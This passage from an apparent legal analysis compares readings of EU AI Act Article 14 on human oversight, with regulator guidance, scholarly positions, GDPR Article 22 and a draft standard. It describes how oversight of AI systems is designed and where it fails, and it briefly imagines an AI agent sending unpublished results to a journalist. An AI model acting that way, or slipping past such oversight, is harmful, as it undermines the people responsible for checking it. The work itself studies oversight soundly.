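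Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fading attention between tests, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a falling rate of overrides. Overrides may also fall because the tool has improved, so the employer would need planted mistakes to tell the difference. The researchers acknowledge that all this amounts to workplace surveillance, and that people who know how they are measured will change their behaviour to score well. A recruiter judged on review time, for example, could leave each file open longer.

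Even a well-designed test does not stay valid indefinitely, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often companies should repeat one, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They also note that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. A software company can plant a refusal based on a misread date and know that it is wrong. But the company would first have to decide what the recruiter should have done if the refusal were unfair under one definition of fairness and fair under another.

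## Which model Article 14 requires: the competing readings

Interpretations of Article 14 differ on whether a recruiter must approve each refusal or need only monitor the tool and be able to step in. The Spanish supervisory agency usually recommends approval for high-risk systems. Two researchers argue that approving outputs and overseeing a system are different jobs. Some lawyers would choose the model according to the risk, and others think the overseer's actual powers matter more than the model's name. Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of "on the loop", but some of it is substantive.

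### In the loop as the norm

The clearest official case for approval is in the guide that AESIA revised in December 2025, which describes three levels of human involvement. In command, which "must always be taken into account", means a person has ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions. In the loop means a person intervenes in every action before it happens. On the loop means the system acts by itself and a person reviews its actions afterwards and can reverse them.

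For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight, "even if the volume of actions is high". It calls on-the-loop oversight "not particularly recommended" because the system could affect people's fundamental rights in ways that are hard to reverse. At either level, people must be able to deactivate the system immediately. The system should also record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. An employer could use those records to see how often its recruiters depart from the system's ranking.

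AESIA applies this advice to two invented systems. A smart insulin pump proposes a patient's next dose from blood readings, and a doctor must validate or adjust it before the patient fills the pump. AESIA requires this because a wrong dose could immediately harm the patient. The other system proposes how much aid a family should receive. A public official examines each application and sets the final amount, because the decision matters so much to the family and isn't urgent.

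These reasons are convincing for the two systems, since waiting for a person does little harm in either case. They would be less convincing for an insulin pump that adjusted the dose every few minutes, because a patient might get no insulin while the doctor was asleep. They also do not fit software that closes a gas valve when it detects a leak.

As a general reading of Article 14, AESIA's preference has less support. The stop function in point (e) presupposes a system that keeps running until somebody halts it, and the article expressly requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification. AESIA could reply that it never claimed otherwise, since its guide isn't binding, recommends in the loop only "usually", and leaves the choice of level to the deployer. A supervisor can sensibly advise companies to do more than the law requires, but a company that follows the advice should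 not assume that the Act required it, or that approval alone satisfies the Act.

AESIA's warning about on-the-loop oversight also covers fewer arrangements than it seems to. Early in the same guide, AESIA paraphrases the 2019 definitions and describes on-the-loop oversight as including intervention while people monitor the system. When it later recommends a level of oversight, AESIA uses the term to mean review after the event, which the 2019 wording doesn't mention.

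A recruiter who has a day to block each refusal fits the earlier description but not the later one. This recruiter isn't in the loop either, because the refusals go out without anyone's approval. AESIA's levels therefore leave out the arrangement that engineers and weapons experts usually call "on the loop". AESIA's reason for caution doesn't apply to that arrangement, because an unsent refusal has no effects to reverse.

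### On the loop by nature

Baum and Laux come to almost the opposite conclusion. Their argument has three steps:

1. Oversight consists of supervising and monitoring a running process and intervening in it.
2. A person who does this acts on the process from outside the chain of events that leads to an output.
3. A person whose approval the process needs is a link in that chain.

Approving an output is therefore not, by itself, oversight of the system. AESIA's doctor, for example, makes a medical decision when validating a dose, but oversees the pump when noticing that its proposed doses have risen gradually all week.

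Requiring a person to make the final decision may add little if that person usually follows the system's recommendation. In 2017, for example, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Where people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that it is automated and to oversee it as if it acted alone.

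Baum and Laux's argument is weakest at its first step, a definition of oversight that already contains most of the conclusion. A senior doctor who must countersign a trainee's prescriptions oversees the trainee in the ordinary sense, although no prescription is valid without the signature. The Act's two-person check is similar. Baum and Laux can answer that the senior doctor has two roles, approving prescriptions and watching for a trainee who keeps making the same mistake. Even if their definition is too narrow for the Act, they are right that an organisation has to provide for both roles, and that an "approve" button provides only for the first.

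Baum and Laux later argued, with two co-authors, that even stepping in while the system runs has its limits when the system is an AI agent (Baum, Kiener and colleagues 2026, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*). Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests. The agent would save her little time if she approved each action, but if she only reviewed general patterns, she could easily miss the one reply that gave a journalist unpublished results.

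Their solution is a "normative agenda" that the leader writes in advance, setting out rules, values and when the agent must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues consider this arguably in line with Article 14.

For a high-risk agent, the agenda would probably not be enough by itself. Someone who writes rules in advance cannot later override an output "in any particular situation" unless the agent refers the case to them or they can check on the agent and stop it. The conditions for referral also cover only problems that somebody foresaw. Baum and colleagues describe advance rules and live intervention as complements, which seems the right way to reconcile their proposal with points (d) and (e).

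### The comparison with the GDPR

Baum and Laux support their reading by comparing Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a person took part in the decision, so a perfunctory approval might be enough to avoid the restriction. Article 14, by contrast, requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux conclude that on-the-loop oversight by a capable person may protect people better than nominal in-the-loop oversight.

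In practice the contrast is smaller. Under the official 2018 guidelines on Article 22, a company cannot avoid the article through token involvement, or "fabricating human involvement", as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes the guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without influencing the result, the decisions are still solely automated. The *SCHUFA* judgment, under which a credit score can itself be an automated decision, also narrows the contrast. Baum and Laux mention the judgment, and they limit their claim to what Article 22 demands "on its wording".

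Article 14 concerns how a provider designs a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from certain solely automated decisions. The GDPR permits these decisions in a few cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene. Outside the permitted cases, a human has to take a meaningful part in the decision.

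An employer or lender therefore cannot treat Article 14 as permission to automate. Even if the lender's reviewers can override the system, as Article 14(4)(d) requires, most of the lender's refusals go out without human review. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of what Article 22 covers, so the GDPR may require a person in the loop for many refusals even where the AI Act does not.

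### A model in proportion to the risk

On another reading, a provider chooses an oversight model by applying Article 14(3), which ties oversight to risk, autonomy and context. The provider would ask how bad a mistake could be, whether outputs take effect automatically, and under what conditions people would have to catch mistakes.

The answer can combine several models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering them by the stakes. People with an overall view ("over the loop") approve the system's use, others monitor it, and someone approves individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups. The lender could let its reviewers veto refusals of small loans and require their approval before refusing a mortgage. An EDPS checklist (2026) also ties oversight of automated decisions to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where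 the risk is high.

The Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło has worked out this reading in most detail, in the article on the legal portal In Principle. Wojdyło finds no general duty to have a person in the loop. Someone should always be in command, normally with a person on the loop as well, and the rest depends on the output:

- If nobody can reverse an output, the overseer must see every case before it takes effect.
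- If people can reverse it, the overseer may review selected cases afterwards, such as those that somebody has challenged. Periodic checks of other cases would be good practice.
- A person must be in the loop for remote biometric identification and for systems that assess the risk that someone will commit a crime. The second requirement comes from Article 5(1)(d), which prohibits certain crime predictions based on profiling but allows AI to support a human assessment.

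Wojdyło's example of an irreversible output is software that watches several thousand students during an exam and can remove anyone it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so an overseer must be able to examine each case before the removal. This may be manageable. If 3,000 students take a three-hour exam and the software flags one in a hundred, the overseer has 30 cases to examine, or one every six minutes. Wojdyło admits that the same standard could be very hard to meet in critical infrastructure.

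One problem with using Article 14(3) in this way is that it mentions measures, not models. A more serious problem is that the provider makes the first assessment of its own product's risks and has an interest in finding them small. Sterz and colleagues also point out that judging each case separately is flexible but creates legal uncertainty.

Wojdyło replies that oversight must meet a minimum. A provider may adjust its intensity, but a human must actually exercise it and be able to halt the system and prevent or reverse its undesirable effects. If a system is too fast for this, the provider should normally change the system, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. This strict reading of "as appropriate and proportionate" would rule out the argument that a product is too fast to oversee.

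It also matters who chooses the level of oversight. AESIA leaves this to the deployer, while Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the measures before the system goes on the market. Wojdyło notes that no provision plainly orders deployers to exercise human oversight, but rejects the reading that they may choose whether to do so. The main reason is that Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. If the instructions provide for a veto, an employer could presumably go further and require approval, but it could not remove the veto.

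Legal scholars have also asked whether the human's position relative to the loop is the best starting point. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, divided the Commission's proposal into three questions: what must be overseen, when, and by whom. A recruiter who has a day to veto refusals and one who reverses them a week later intervene at different times, even if a company describes both as on the loop.

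Melanie Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2025 commentary on the Act, thinks people are not great at double-checking algorithms but can provide an "ear" for those whom a decision affects, according to a summary of an interview with her (Leiden University, 2026). This complicates the idea that a higher risk calls for a person in the loop. If the main danger is that the lender's software miscalculates, better testing may help more than another approver. A person can help a great deal, including on appeal, when the danger is that nobody listens to an applicant whose circumstances are unusual. Fink also warns organisations against weakening their other safeguards because a human is in the loop.

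### The overseer's powers

Sterz and colleagues do not start from a model at all. They compare their four conditions for effective oversight with the Act:

| Condition | What it means | How an overseer might lack it | Closest provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | being able to make a relevant change to the system or its effects | the "stop" button doesn't work | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), and "authority" in Article 26(2) |
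| Access to the relevant facts | knowing enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it | the screen doesn't show why the tool refused someone | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), partly (b), and "competence" and "training" in Article 26(2) |
| Self-control | being able to choose an available action and carry it out | the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), partly (b) |
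| Fitting intentions | wanting to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests | a racist overseer overwrites high rankings of people of colour | hardly any |

On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. So if a recruiter has no way to hold back a refusal, the employer cannot fairly hold them responsible for letting it go out, whatever their job title.

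None of the four conditions concerns a person's place in the loop. An approver with ten seconds per file has causal power but too little knowledge. A recruiter who has a day to veto refusals, with the doubtful ones flagged, may satisfy all four.

The condition about intentions draws attention to a conflict between an overseer's tasks that the models do not capture. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates and is also responsible for preventing unfairness. These tasks conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The conflict is the same whether the manager approves each refusal or vetoes a few.

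This reading fits the text of Article 14, which lists abilities without using any of the three names. It also explains why the list seems uneven. Sterz and colleagues call Article 14(4) "a loose collection of items", with a very specific "stop" button beside a vague duty to enable understanding. Their conditions help to find gaps in the list. For example, the article requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input, although a recruiter may need to know that the tool misread a CV.

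A software engineer might object that "sufficient" causal power and "fitting" intentions are no easier to build than "effective" oversight, while a rule that no output is released without a click is easy to build and test. Sterz and colleagues accept the vagueness because different systems call for different degrees of power and knowledge, and they leave open how much is enough. Article 14(3) partly fills that gap by tying the required degree to risk, autonomy and context, so these two readings work better together than as alternatives.

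Unlike the oversight models, the four conditions don't address whether a system holds its outputs when the overseer is ill or overwhelmed. This gap may be a good reason to require approval for a system that can do irreversible harm within minutes, even if its overseer is excellent.

### What remains once "on the loop" is defined

Part of the dispute is about words, as a comparison of the definitions shows.

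| Source | What "on the loop" means | Can the person act before the output takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA, paraphrasing the 2019 guidelines | intervening during the life cycle and in monitoring | apparently yes |
| AESIA, recommending a level | reviewing actions afterwards and reversing them if necessary | no |
| Baum and Laux | correcting a process that would otherwise run without the person | yes, if the involvement is synchronous |
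| In Principle | monitoring an automated process before, during or after its effects | only in the first variant |

Sources also define other labels differently. AESIA treats *ex ante* oversight as in-the-loop oversight, while Wojdyło treats it as the strictest form of on-the-loop oversight. Wojdyło uses "real-time" for oversight that comes too late to prevent an effect, whereas the EDPS uses it for the period in which a person can still prevent one. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to checking compliance, lists manual override and supervisory control under "human in the loop", although most engineers would classify both as on-the-loop.

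Much of the disagreement disappears once the oversight arrangement is specified. Suppose the ranking tool holds each refusal for a day, during which a recruiter reviews it and can block it. AESIA's objection to late review doesn't apply. Baum and Laux would class the recruiter as on the loop, and Wojdyło would recognise the arrangement as the strictest version of the same model. Sterz and colleagues would ask whether the recruiter has enough information and time, but none of them would have an obvious reason to reject the arrangement.

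In the exam example, the same arrangement can have two names. If the software must wait for the overseer to confirm each removal, the overseer is a gate and therefore in the loop under Baum and Laux's test. AESIA would also recommend this arrangement as in the loop, but Wojdyło classifies it as on the loop.

AESIA advises against review after the event for high-risk systems in general, while Wojdyło accepts it for reversible outputs and would use complaints to select which cases to review. Wojdyło's position is reasonable for job refusals that a recruiter can correct the next day, but AESIA has the better argument on family benefits. A family that receives too little may go without necessities before anyone corrects the amount, and it may never complain because it doesn't know that the software made a mistake.

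Another disagreement concerns a provider that offers a veto but doesn't expect anyone to look at every case. Wojdyło's rule requires an overseer to see every irreversible output, which at the lender would take forty times as many reviewers. The rule would also remove most of the difference between a veto and an approval. If the overseer doesn't get to a case in time, a veto system lets it through unseen, which breaks the rule, while an approval system makes it wait. For irreversible outputs, Wojdyło's version of on-the-loop oversight therefore leads in practice to a person in the loop, except where waiting is itself dangerous.

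If Baum and Laux are right that approving and overseeing are separate jobs, a company that has approvers still needs someone to look for patterns across their decisions. Article 14(4)(a), on detecting anomalies, supports this distinction.

### The draft European standard

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight of AI systems in any sector, prEN 18229-3, which may settle some of these questions for providers. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Human oversight was originally planned for Part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency, and the German engineering association VDE still describes it that way. AESIA's guide also refers readers to Part 1.

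The draft has no legal effect yet, and the standards bodies can still change it in response to comments. If they adopt it as a harmonised standard and the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, systems that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 14 it covers. Following it will remain voluntary. Sterz and colleagues stress that the presumption will not bind the courts, which would still have to examine in a dispute whether the oversight was effective under Article 14(1). They see a risk that a standard based too closely on the vague list in Article 14(4) would fail that examination.

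The table of contents published by DIN divides oversight measures into "retrospective review", "alert-triggered intervention" and "continuous monitoring". These categories describe when a person looks at the system and what prompts them to look. Separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and for bringing the system to a safe state, follow the wording of the Act. Neither the table of contents nor DIN's public abstract uses the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command".

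No general category has a heading for prior approval. The only heading that clearly suggests an approval step is in the part on remote biometric identification, and it covers technical means of preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". The same part includes mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent, so the standard may settle whether the second reviewer is allowed to see the first one's answer.

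Other headings cover the time available to react and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The committee seems to have organised the draft around abilities, timing and risk, much as Sterz and colleagues and Wojdyło do, instead of choosing a model. For providers that would rather correct outputs than hold them back, the clause on retrospective review will matter most, because AESIA and Wojdyło disagree about when such review is enough.
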